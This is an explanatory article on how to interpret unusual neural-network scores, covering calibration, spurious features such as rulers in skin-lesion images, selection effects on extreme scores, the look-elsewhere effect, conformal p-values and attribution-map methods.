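# Explaining an Unusual Neural Network Score: Real Pattern or Spurious Feature

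## What an unusual score can mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets using examples. After training, the network turns any input of the right format, such as a photograph or a radio recording, into one or more output numbers. Most inputs from a given source get similar outputs, but occasionally one gets an outlier score, far from the rest, and somebody has to interpret it. A network that gives a mole a 0.99 for melanoma may have responded to a growth pattern that the doctor overlooked or to something in the photograph unrelated to the mole, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

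The target property is what users want the score to indicate, in this case whether the mole is a melanoma. A feature is a pattern in the input that the network computes and uses, whether or not people have a name for it. A score always reflects one or more features, but it reflects the target property only if those features correlate with it.

### From input to score

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Its last layer produces one raw number for each class, the logit, which can have any size and either sign. Most classifiers then convert the logits z₁ to z_K into numbers that look like probabilities, using the softmax function:

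probability of class k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The softmax outputs are all positive and add up to one, and the largest is the classifier's confidence. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying the logits by five raises the top probability to 0.993. Subtracting ten from each logit doesn't change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A photograph of a teacup, sent to a network trained to classify only skin diseases, therefore gets skin-disease probabilities that add up to one, however badly it fits every class.

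This formula does not guarantee that predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 are correct 80 times in 100. A network with that property is called calibrated, and Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that most networks of the time were not. On a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, an old five-layer network had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Part of the reason is that training loss falls as the correct class gets a higher probability, so a large network that already classifies nearly every training image correctly can still lower its loss by raising its confidence. Guo and colleagues also found a remedy that takes little computation, temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number chosen on held-out data.

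Newer networks tend to be better calibrated. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 image models in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* and found several recent families both accurate and well calibrated, although calibration error still generally grew as they corrupted the images more severely. According to *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), current models remain well calibrated even on strongly altered data, and the confidence of one family, ConvNeXt, is lower than its accuracy. So a user cannot tell whether a given network is overconfident without measuring its calibration.

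Calibration describes averages over groups, so even a good measurement of it gives limited information about a single strange input. Suppose a network's predictions at 0.99 are right 99 times in 100. If one in a hundred of those predictions concerns a photograph with some odd feature, the network can be wrong about every such photograph and still count as perfectly calibrated.

A network can also assign a high probability to one class when an input is far from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) traces this problem to the architecture. ReLU networks, a very common type, use units that pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function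 of the input plus a constant. An input multiplied by a larger and larger factor eventually enters a region that stretches to infinity and stays there. From then on, the gap between the top logit and the others grows in proportion to the factor, so the top class's softmax probability approaches one. The paper proves this for almost every starting input, under a mild condition on the network.

Pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem does not directly cover real photographs, but the same paper also reports measurements on them. A network trained on ten classes of animals and vehicles had an average confidence of 0.949 on test images of those classes, 0.800 on photographs of house numbers and 0.825 on blurred random noise. Temperature scaling cannot fix the behavior far from the training data, because dividing a gap by a constant does not stop it from growing without limit.

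An anomaly detector works without a list of diseases or objects. In a simple version, engineers represent each input as numbers and score a new input by its distance from the nearest normal examples. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes how both these detectors and those built on classifier confidence then apply a threshold to the score to separate inliers from outliers. Classifiers can also use distance. Hein and colleagues proved that one such classifier, the radial basis function network, gives every class nearly equal probability when an input is far from all training examples. With ten classes, each gets about a tenth, whereas a ReLU network may give one class a probability near one for the same input.

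A high anomaly score means only that the input is far from the normal examples by the chosen measure of distance. If that measure compares pixel brightness, an underexposed picture of a harmless mole can score higher than a well-lit picture of a melanoma. A rare disease and a new camera can produce the same high score.

### The ruler beside the mole

Around 2017, a team at Stanford trained a network on nearly 130,000 images of skin lesions. On test images, it distinguished malignant lesions from benign ones about as well as dermatologists did. Roberto Novoa, a dermatologist on the team, later described a flaw to The Daily Beast. Dermatologists tend to lay a ruler beside a lesion only when it worries them, so rulers appeared more often with cancer in the training images. Novoa said in Dermatology Times' *The artificial brain as doctor* that when a new image contained a ruler, the network was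 "more likely to call it cancer".

The association need not be strong for a network to learn it. *Interpretations are useful* (2019) reports what it calls a very rough count of a public collection of skin images, in which a ruler or similar measure appeared in 13% of the cancerous images and 5% of the benign ones. Networks trained on the collection learned to use this difference. Suppose that one lesion in ten is cancerous. Among 1,000 images, 13 of the 100 cancers and 45 of the 900 benign lesions would then appear with a ruler, so 22% of the 58 lesions with rulers would be cancers. In the collection, a ruler would therefore raise the probability of cancer from 10% to 22%, and because training favors anything that reduces error, it tends to make the network use the ruler.

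The ruler is a spurious feature, or shortcut, which is a feature that goes with the target property in the training data but has no reliable connection to it elsewhere. The link exists only because of a habit of doctors. In a clinic that photographs every mole with a ruler, the 22% drops back to 10%, yet the network still adds the same amount to its scores. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it is used on. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021) point out in *Skin Deep Unlearning* that, for skin images, the usual assumption that the two match often fails in practice. Clinics use different brands of camera, and networks can easily tell camera models apart, so the camera could also become a spurious feature wherever one hospital sees more cancers than another.

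Where the habit persists, the ruler does indicate that a doctor was suspicious. A network that raises its score because of the ruler can look accurate in a test on old photographs, but it is of little use to the doctor because the score only reflects a suspicion the doctor already had.

Novoa's account is an observation about one network. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, ran an experiment on another, a product already approved for sale. They took images of 130 lesions, 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, and digitally added scale bars from different manufacturers, making six altered sets to compare with the originals. Without scale bars, the network correctly cleared 87.9% of the moles. With four of the six bars, that share fell to between 43.9% and zero. At zero, the network flagged all 107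 moles. The share of melanomas it caught did not change significantly, but 23 melanomas are too few to rule out a modest change.

Only two of the bars significantly damaged the network's ability to rank melanomas above moles. So at least two others ruined its classifications but left the ranking roughly unchanged, which is what one would expect if a bar raises all scores by a similar amount. A mole's score can therefore be extreme compared with those of moles photographed in the ordinary way but unremarkable compared with those of moles shown with the same bar.

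### Signal, noise and artifact

An outlier score may reflect a real pattern or random noise, but Cameron Buckner, a philosopher at the University of Houston, argued in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) that these are not the only possibilities. He was writing about adversarial examples, inputs that someone has changed slightly so that a network's output changes greatly. Many researchers first attributed them to noise that the networks had memorized. Experiments then suggested that some of the patterns involved predict the right labels on new, natural images, which memorized noise would not do. Buckner thinks such patterns still need not be real properties of the things in the images. They could also be artifacts, which are systematic, repeatable products of the way an instrument or a processing method interacts with the world.

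A lens flare is the simplest of his examples. The bright spots and streaks in a photograph taken toward the sun predict the position and strength of the light source. But they are not in the scene itself, and their look depends as much on the diameter and filtering of the lens as on the sun. A network could learn to recognize sunny scenes by their flares and do well until the photographers changed lenses.

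The Gibbs phenomenon is closer to what happens inside a computer. A Fourier series approximates a signal as a sum of smooth waves of different frequencies, and the sum overshoots near sudden jumps. If a signal switches between −1 and +1, the sum rises past +1 just after the upward jump before it settles. With five waves, the peak is about 1.18 and comes a twentieth of a cycle after the jump. With 125 waves, the peak is still about 1.18, but it comes within a five-hundredth of a cycle. Adding waves makes the overshoot narrower, but no finite number removes it. The overshoot is therefore very useful for locating the jump but unreliable for measuring the signal's height.

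Whether the overshoot is a fault depends on how the result will be used. In the published version of the argument, Buckner imagines applying a Fourier method to recordings of the heart. The overshoot may help someone who wants the heart rate, because it accentuates the parts of each beat, but it could lead to serious mistakes for someone who needs the voltage to calibrate a pacemaker. Artifacts can even be used for measurement once people understand what causes them. The Doppler effect makes a passing train's horn seem to change pitch, which misleads a naive listener, but weather forecasters use the same effect to estimate the speed of what they are tracking.

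This dependence on purpose makes the category harder to apply than the examples suggest, as Buckner admits. We also can't sort patterns by whether people can see them. Some animals have four types of color-detecting cell in the retina, where most humans have three, and they can see contrasts in a bird's plumage that looks uniformly dull to us. Our inability to see those contrasts doesn't make them artifacts. A network's unfamiliar feature might be a real pattern, like the contrasts in the plumage, or an artifact, like the lens flare. Either could help the network predict successfully, so Buckner went on to propose other tests, such as checking whether very different methods find the same pattern.

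Papers on skin images often call rulers artifacts too, meaning roughly anything in the picture that gets in the way of the lesion. A ruler is not an artifact in Buckner's sense, because it is a real object that lay in front of the camera and the network detects it correctly. It is spurious because its link to cancer is unreliable. An artifact may be quite reliably linked to the target property, as the overshoot is to the jump.

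### How far the comparison with optical illusions goes

Buckner lists perceptual illusions among his artifacts, and the comparison is useful up to a point. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines have equal length, but the one whose ends have outward-pointing fins looks longer than the one with arrowheads. Most people see this every time, even after measuring the lines. Their response is consistent, but it isn't caused by a difference in length. A network that reacts to rulers is also consistent for the wrong reason. It returns the same score when run again on the same photograph, and a second network trained on the same images may well make the same mistake, so neither kind of agreement is strong evidence that the score reflects a real pattern.

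The comparison is looser in other respects. A viewer of the two lines misjudges their length, whereas the skin network detects the ruler correctly but is wrong about what it indicates. Anyone can also check the lines by measuring them, while an outlier score is often interesting because nobody has yet established the truth about the input. Finally, people can notice that a cloud looks like a dog without believing it is one. Buckner reports a suggestion by two psychologists that image networks never learned the distinction between looking like something and being it because nobody trained them on it. A classifier's score for "dog" does not record mere resemblance separately.

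### Three questions about any outlier score

The first step in explaining an outlier score is to identify which parts of the input moved it. Winkler and colleagues could do this for the scale bars because they changed only the bars and kept the lesions the same. Attribution maps, which divide a score among the pixels or words of an input, are meant to identify these parts without such an experiment, but a bright patch on a map has to be interpreted with care. *CAMEO* (2026) reports that one mapping method consistently highlights a ruler that recurs in the upper right corner of images in a standard skin collection, because the method responds strongly to sharp, high-contrast edges.

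Knowing which part of an image affected the score doesn't tell us which feature the network detected there. A person would call all six scale bars rulers, but only four of them made the network flag far more harmless moles. The network was evidently responding to something that only some manufacturers' bars have, perhaps their thickness or contrast, rather than to the presence of a scale. The error rates alone can't identify that feature.

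Researchers still need to find out whether that feature tracks the target property in the setting where people rely on the score. They could not learn this from the network alone, even if they understood it completely, because the answer depends on facts outside it. With rulers, for example, it depends on how doctors in a particular clinic use them. A biopsy can supply the needed facts about a mole.

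## Why selecting the highest scores also selects errors

An analyst can learn a good deal about a high score from probability theory before looking inside the network. How far to trust the score depends on how rare the target property is, how many inputs the network scored and how often it makes very large errors.

### Rare targets

Suppose a detector scans 1,000,000 inputs, such as short stretches of radio recordings, and 100 of them have the target property. The detector flags 90% of those 100 and only 0.1% of the rest. It then flags 90 inputs that have the property and about 1,000 that don't, so only about 8% of the flagged inputs have the property.

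The 0.1% looks small, but it applies to almost ten thousand times as many inputs as the 90% does. In general,

false share of flagged inputs = b / (b + g × r)

where b is the share of ordinary inputs that the detector flags, g is the share of genuine inputs that it flags, and r is the number of genuine inputs per ordinary one. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, give a version of this formula and point out that b and g belong to the detector, whereas the false share also depends on the sample. If 10,000 of the million inputs were genuine, the same detector would flag 9,000 of them and 990 others, and about 90% of its flags would be right.

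A rate of 8% can still be useful. A randomly chosen input has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being genuine, and a flagged one has about a 1 in 12 chance, so a team that can check the 1,090 flagged inputs will find most of the genuine ones. Treating a single flag as 90% or 99.9% certain would be a mistake.

A stricter threshold reduces the share of errors among the selected inputs only if genuine inputs become more common, relative to errors, at higher scores, which is not always the case.

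### Half of an extreme score can be error

Suppose that each score S is the sum of the input's true quality Q, which measures how strongly it has the target property, and an error E. Suppose also that Q and E are independent and that each follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one. The expected quality of an input with score s is then

E[Q | S = s] = s × var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(E)) = s/2

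A score of 4 could come from a quality of 4 and no error, or from a quality of 2 and an error of 2. The second is about 55 times as likely here. The normal curve falls by a larger factor with each step away from its center, so two moderately unusual values together are more likely than one very unusual value.

The highest of a million such scores is about 6.9 on average. The input with that score has an expected quality and an expected error of about 3.4 each, although the average error over all inputs is zero. About 300 of the million inputs have a quality above 3.4, so the top scorer is very good but probably not the best.

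Rerunning the network would not reveal this error. A new measurement with an independent error would be about 3.4 on average, because nobody selected the input based on that measurement.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where people estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. In its simplest example, three options are worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever picks it should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With a million such options, the average disappointment would be 4.9. The disappointment shrinks when the true values are further apart. A later correction changed some of the paper's simulated numbers but not this pattern (Smith and Winkler,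 2007).

Smith and Winkler's proposed remedy was Bayesian adjustment, which they called "disciplined skepticism". The analyst first estimates how much true values vary across the whole group and how large the errors are, then pulls each estimate toward the group's average. Halving the score of 6.9 is one such adjustment. A paper that appeared a year after Smith and Winkler's overlapped with it a lot and also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, the general form of this method, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog.

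If all errors have the same variance, the adjustment lowers every score but keeps the order. Otherwise, the order can change. For example, an input with a score of 5 and an error variance of 1 has an expected quality of 2.5, while one with a score of 6 and an error variance of 4 has an expected quality of only 1.2. This matters for outliers because a network's errors may well be larger on inputs unlike its training data. However, the analyst needs to know the variances, and estimating them usually requires a set of inputs whose true quality is known.

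Spurious features also add to the error, and they are more common among the highest-scoring inputs. If, with the same normal distributions as above, one input in ten contains a ruler that adds 2 to the score but is unrelated to quality, then about 96% of the inputs that score above 6 contain a ruler. Someone who looked only at those inputs could easily conclude that rulers indicate quality.

### When very large errors are common

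The even split between quality and error depends on the normal curve. Some quantities, such as financial returns, produce extreme values far more often than a normal distribution would. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Formally, for every positive number t,

e^(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved what such errors do to selection. They were concerned with reward models, which score the answers of language models, but two of their theorems cover any score that is the sum of a quality and an independent error. One assumes that the error has a heavy tail of a standard, well-behaved kind and that the tail of quality is sufficiently lighter. As the threshold t rises, the expected quality of the inputs that pass it then approaches the average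 quality of all inputs:

E[Q | Q + E ≥ t] → E[Q]

When error is heavy-tailed and quality is light-tailed, an extreme score gives, in the limit, no information about expected quality. A huge error is only a little less likely than a large one, while the probability of higher quality falls rapidly. An enormous score therefore most likely comes from an enormous error on an input of ordinary quality.

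Suppose quality is still normally distributed, but the error follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks like a normal curve near the center but has a heavy tail. Expected quality rises with the score at first and peaks at about 1, for scores between 3 and 4. It then falls to about 0.4 at a score of 10 and 0.04 at a score of 100. The top score among a million inputs usually exceeds 100, so the top scorer's expected quality is hardly better than that of a random input and well below that of an input scoring 4.

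The same thing happens when the target property is either present or absent. Suppose its presence adds 3 to the score. With normal errors of variance one, a score of 6 multiplies the odds that the property is present by about 700,000. With the t-distributed errors, a score of 6 multiplies them by about 11 and a score of 100 by only 1.13. No score multiplies them by more than 23. If 100 inputs in a million have the property, even an input with the score that raises the odds most has only about a 1 in 400 chance of having it.

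The other theorem covers errors with light tails. Suppose the probability of an error above t + 1, divided by the probability of an error above t, approaches zero as t grows, as it does for normally distributed errors. If quality also has no upper limit, expected quality rises without bound as the score threshold rises. The highest scores can therefore be the most informative or almost worthless, depending on the shape of the error's tail. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two reward models, and these looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests but doesn't prove that the errors are light-tailed too.

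### When error depends on quality

Both theorems assume that error and quality are independent, and Kwa and colleagues think this is often false in practice. Their example shows that without independence, light tails alone don't ensure that expected quality keeps rising with the score threshold. Quality is normally distributed with variance 1. Inputs with a quality between −1 and 1 get a normally distributed error with variance 4, and all others get no error. The errors average zero at every level of quality, so the scores look unbiased. But an input of quality 10 is so rare that nearly every score of 10 belongs to a mediocre input with a large error. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of expected quality as zero. For these distributions the limit is one, but their conclusion holds because expected quality still levels off as the threshold rises.

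A negative correlation between quality and error can do more damage. If both are normally distributed, the error has twice the standard deviation of quality, and their correlation is −0.6, then expected quality falls as the score rises, across the whole range. Dependence can also make high scores more informative than they would be if error and quality were independent. For example, where doctors lay rulers beside the moles that worry them, the ruler tends to add more to the scores of real melanomas. We can't tell which case applies from the scores alone, because each score is only the sum of quality and error.

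### Searching in many places

Physicists looking for new particles face a version of the same problem. They usually express the strength of a result as a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing new is there. If they chose one place to look in advance, they can take the p-value at face value. If they scan many places and report the most striking one, they need the probability that any of the places would look so striking by chance. For N independent places, it is

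global p = 1 − (1 − local p)^N

With 1,000 places searched and a smallest local p-value of 0.001, the global p-value is 0.63, so a result like this would occur by chance more than half the time.

This is the look-elsewhere effect, and the ratio of the global to the local p-value is the trial factor. In a scan over a continuous quantity, such as the unknown mass of a particle, neighboring positions share most of their data, so counting positions would overcorrect. Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, derived an approximation for the most common case:

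trial factor ≈ 1 + 1.25 × N × Z

N is the effective number of independent regions, and Z is the local significance in standard deviations. When the ATLAS experiment at CERN announced the Higgs boson, the local p-value was 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ and the global p-value was 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, a trial factor of about 100. The result was still convincing after this correction. *Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives a trial factor of roughly 300 for a search for gamma-ray lines from galaxy clusters.

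People underestimate this effect when they judge by eye. Grosso and colleagues retell a story from physicist Luis Alvarez's Nobel lecture about a program that hid an experimenter's real histogram among a hundred simulated ones containing no new particle. The first experimenter to use it judged two of the simulated histograms significant and dismissed all the others, including his own.

Training a network can itself involve searching many parts of the data, without anyone counting how many. In *Look everywhere effects in anomaly detection*, the physicists Hein, Nachman and Shih (2025) first sorted 25,000 random points into 25 bins. When they picked the bin that most exceeded its expected count and tested it on the same points, the p-values were far too small. A neural network trained to find regions with too many points had the same problem, because it had adapted to chance clusters throughout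 the data. Testing on fresh points gave correct p-values. But setting aside half of the data for testing left less for training, and in simulated particle collisions this made the detectors less sensitive to a real signal.

### Turning a raw score into a p-value

An anomaly detector's raw score of 17.5 has no meaning until somebody knows how often ordinary inputs score that high. Conformal calibration supplies this comparison without any assumption about the network or the shape of the score distribution. Araz and Spannowsky (2026), in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, apply it to particle physics. They set aside n ordinary inputs that played no part in training, compute their scores s₁ to s_n, and give a new input with score s the p-value

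p(s) = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above s) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 999 calibration scores are at least 17.5, the new input gets a p-value of 5/1,000, or 0.005.

An ordinary input gets a p-value of α or less with probability at most α, provided that the new score and the n calibration scores are exchangeable. This means that every order of the n + 1 scores is equally likely, so the new score is equally likely to take any rank. For α = 0.005 and n = 999, the new score must be among the top five of 1,000 to get a p-value of 0.005 or less, and the chance of that is at most 5 in 1,000. The guarantee depends only on ranks, so it holds even when the scores have heavy tails.

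With n calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so strong claims require many inputs. Araz and Spannowsky calculate that a single collision would need about three million calibration inputs to reach a p-value of 3 × 10⁻⁷, the usual standard for a discovery in particle physics.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that a user with one unlucky set can repeatedly get p-values that are too small, and they construct more cautious p-values that protect most users against this. Sharing one calibration set also makes the p-values of different inputs dependent on each other. Fisher's test, a standard method for combining independent p-values, should give false alarms 5% of the time at its usual setting, but the rate rises to 20.5% when there are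 three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms, or ordinary inputs, on a shortlist to at most q, even when the p-values share a calibration set. It sorts m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than q × k/m, and keeps the first k inputs. Araz and Spannowsky tested it with q = 0.1 on 200 simulated regions, ten of which contained a signal, and it selected all ten plus two false ones. In the opening example, a shortlist of 100 out of a million inputs at the same q would need p-values of 0.00001 or less, which requires at least 99,999 calibration inputs.

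Even valid p-values do not ensure that a detector finds the anomalies. In the simulations in *Beyond Validity* (2026), sharing a calibration set made the detector more likely to find at least half of the anomalies in some set-ups and less likely in others.

### A false discovery from mismatched calibration

Exchangeability fails when the calibration inputs differ from the new ones for an uninteresting reason. Araz and Spannowsky demonstrate this with a public set of simulated particle collisions. They trained a classifier to separate collisions in one mass range from those in neighboring ranges, and used the neighbors for calibration. A new particle would appear as an excess of collisions inside the chosen range. But the properties the classifier used also change gradually with mass in ordinary collisions, so those inside the range looked slightly unusual. These ordinary collisions got p-values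 of 0.05 or less 8.7% of the time instead of 5%.

Over about 62,000 collisions, this small bias added up to an apparent excess of 46 standard deviations. Only 0.6% of the collisions contained the simulated new particle, too few to explain the excess. Increasing the calibration set from 100 to 380,000 collisions left the rate near 8.7%.

Weighting each calibration collision by how common its score was inside the range, divided by how common it was outside, returned the rate to 5.0% and reduced the excess to 0.2 standard deviations. The drawback was that the weights came from data that included the new particle, so part of any real signal could look like a harmless difference between ranges. In tests with added signal, the typical p-value of a signal collision roughly doubled. The method could still find the particle, with a global significance of 7.4 standard deviations, when the data had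 about twice the original share of signal and the calibration data were nearly clean.

Calibration doesn't remove the look-elsewhere effect either. In a simulated scan of 60 windows, Araz and Spannowsky corrected a local p-value of 0.0005 to a global p-value of 0.06. Their correction looks conservative, since multiplying 0.0005 by 60 gives an upper limit of 0.03, but the excess is weak evidence at either value.

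### Rare for what reason?

A conformal p-value of 0.001 means that the score is rare among inputs like those in the calibration set, not that the input has a 99.9% chance of being genuine. A million ordinary inputs will produce about a thousand p-values that small.

The basic formula also cannot correct the ranking. The p-value never increases as the score rises, so an input ranked first because of a large error still has the smallest p-value. If all the calibration photographs came from one camera, a harmless mole photographed with another camera can get a p-value of 0.001, which correctly measures how unusual the photograph is.

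For this reason, Grosso and colleagues recommend treating an open-ended anomaly search as a screening step and basing any claim of discovery on a targeted test of fresh data. They add that even for screening, physicists need some way to tell why the detector flagged a region, including which properties of the data make it unusual. Otherwise, they could spend their follow-up time on flaws in their model of ordinary collisions.

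## What attribution maps calculate and what they cannot prove

An attribution map divides an input's score among the parts of the input, and it is the usual way to find out which parts moved the score. Different methods can produce different maps for the same network and photograph because they calculate different quantities.

On a simple enough model they all agree. Suppose that a model scores photographs of moles with the formula

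score = 2 × lesion + 3 × ruler

where "lesion" is 1 if the photograph shows a suspicious growth pattern and 0 otherwise, and "ruler" is 1 or 0 in the same way. A photograph with both scores 5, and one with neither scores 0. When the second photograph is the point of comparison, every method below gives 2 to the lesion and 3 to the ruler. Real networks are rarely sums of separate terms, and on them the methods start to differ.

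### From gradients to integrated gradients

The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input. Each slope measures how fast the score changes when that number alone changes slightly. Software can compute all the slopes in one backward pass through the network, using the same chain-rule calculation as in training. For the mole model, the slopes are 2 and 3 for every input.

The gradient describes a network's slope only in the immediate surroundings of the input, and the slope varies from place to place. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a tiny network whose output equals x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient attributes none of the output to x, even though the output rose from 0 to 1 only because x rose from 0 to 2.

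Their own method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline, an input chosen to represent the absence of whatever the user wants to explain. The computer moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x and records the slopes along the way. For each part of the input, it then multiplies the average slope by the distance that this part traveled:

attribution of part i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

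F is the score, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, people approximate the integral by averaging the slope at 20 to 300 points along the path. In the tiny network, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance from baseline to input is 2, so x gets an attribution of 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the whole change in the output.

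The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Curved paths from the baseline to the input also give complete maps, but they divide the score differently. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two features with the same values and interchangeable roles.

### The choice of baseline

If the mole photograph is instead compared with one that also has a ruler but no suspicious pattern, the baseline score is 3, and the map gives 2 to the lesion and nothing to the ruler. Both maps are correct, but the earlier one explains why the photograph scores 5 rather than 0, while this one explains the difference between 5 and 3. In a clinic that photographs every mole with a ruler, the second comparison is the useful one, because the presence of a ruler can't explain why one mole scores higher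 than another.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline with a score near zero, such as a black image for networks that recognize objects. With a black baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for any black pixel in the photograph, so the formula gives that pixel no credit, however much the network relies on its darkness. This is a problem for photographs of moles, where dark patches are often what matters.

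Researchers have also tried random noise, blurred copies and the most distant possible image as baselines. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in brain imaging, geoscience and other fields which found that different baselines can lead to very different maps, and a broad comparison on images that found no single best baseline. The paper suggests choosing a baseline on the decision boundary, where the network favors no class over another. The network may favor one class even for a black image, which looks neutral to a person. The proposal is sensible for classifiers, although the paper's experiments used only synthetic data.

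A common attribution test covers up part of the input to see how the output changes. An outlier altered this way is still unlike the training data, so the network may respond erratically. Shen and Melchior (2023), in *Multiscale Feature Attribution for Outliers*, reversed this test for a detector that assigns a log-probability to each galaxy spectrum, a record of the galaxy's light at different wavelengths. They pasted one segment of an outlier at a time into ordinary spectra and measured how far the log-probability fell. They repeated this with segments from 1 to 1,024 pixels wide, since an unusual feature can be narrow or broad.

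The demonstration of the new method used a spectrum with two known oddities. A calibration problem in the instrument had distorted roughly the left third of the spectrum, and some emission lines had two peaks instead of the usual one, which may indicate matter moving at different velocities. The new method highlighted both oddities, while gradient-based maps largely missed the calibration problem. A user who saw only the gradient-based maps could have attributed the whole outlier score to the astronomically interesting lines.

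### Shapley values

Shapley values come from the theory of how to share costs or gains among participants. To apply them to a score, the computer puts the parts of the input in some order and starts from the baseline. It switches the parts to their actual values one by one and records how much the score changes at each switch. It repeats this for every possible order and gives each part its average change:

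attribution of part i = (1/n!) × Σ [F(earlier parts and i switched) − F(earlier parts switched)]

The sum runs over all n! orders of the n parts. SHAP, a widely used family of methods, approximates these values.

Shapley values are complete, like integrated gradients, but the two methods can divide the same score differently. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers. Moving from a baseline of (0, 0) to an input of (1, 3) raises the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients give the first number all the credit because it is the smaller one along the whole straight path between those points. Shapley values switch the numbers from baseline to input one at a time and average the credit over both orders. The output stays at 0 until both have switched, so the second to switch gets all the credit in each order, and each number averages 0.5. Sundararajan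 and colleagues concede that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective".

An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 pixels and far too many possible orders to try, so software has to sample the orders or group the pixels. The intermediate images mix the photograph with the baseline, and some look nothing like the training data. The network's erratic responses to those images can affect the map.

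### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, passes the score backward through the network. The output unit begins with the whole score. Each unit then splits its amount among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed, until the amounts reach the pixels. A basic version of the rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ] × Rⱼ

where aᵢ is the activation of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to unit j in the next layer, and R is the amount of the score that a unit holds. If a unit that holds 3 received contributions of 4 and 2, it passes 2 to the first source and 1 to the second. The common ε-LRP adds a small number to the denominator so that the computer never divides by something close to zero.

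LRP depends on the network's wiring as well as on its outputs. These two small networks have the same output for every input:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 1)

ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both networks return 1. The rule above gives x₁ and x₂ attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline give 1.5 and −0.5 in both. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this dependence on how the network is implemented a defect, and it is one if the map is supposed to explain the score. It may matter less to someone who wants to know how a particular network computed the score.

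### LIME's local linear fit

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, only needs to run the model, without access to its weights. The software divides the input into parts, such as words or patches of an image, and makes many copies with random parts removed. It scores every copy, gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and fits a linear formula by choosing the numbers b that minimize

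Σₖ πₖ × [F(zₖ) − b₀ − Σᵢ bᵢzₖᵢ]²

Here πₖ is the weight of copy k, and zₖᵢ is 1 if that copy keeps part i and 0 if it doesn't. The fitted coefficients b₁, b₂ and so on make up the map. For the mole model they are exactly 2 and 3. For a network with a nonlinear score, they summarize its average behavior over the copies. This summary depends on the size of the patches, what replaces the missing ones and how quickly the weights fall with distance.

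LIME's inventors hoped it would help people decide when to trust a prediction. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) quotes the inventors' example of a model that predicts flu. LIME shows that sneezing and a headache counted toward the prediction and a lack of fatigue counted against it, and a doctor can then judge whether the prediction makes sense. The inventors also tested LIME on a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the photos.

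### Correct about the model, no information about cancer

The mole map would give that doctor accurate information about the model, since removing the ruler lowers the score by 3, as the map indicates. But the map doesn't show whether rulers track cancer. The formulas above use only the model, the input and, in most cases, a baseline or altered copies of the input. They don't include a diagnosis, so the map would be the same however a clinic's doctors used rulers. A doctor can supply the missing knowledge about rulers, but when the highlighted feature is unfamiliar, nobody may know enough to do this.

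Haufe and colleagues show that a model can be correct even when its map gives credit to something unrelated to the disease. For example, one sensor might measure a disease signal minus some interference, while a second measures the interference alone. A model that adds the two readings recovers the disease signal perfectly. If the signal is 1 and the interference is 4, the readings are −3 and 4, and a map with a zero baseline gives the sensors attributions of −3 and 4. The interference sensor gets the larger credit because the model needs its reading to recover the signal, even though that reading has no statistical connection with the disease.

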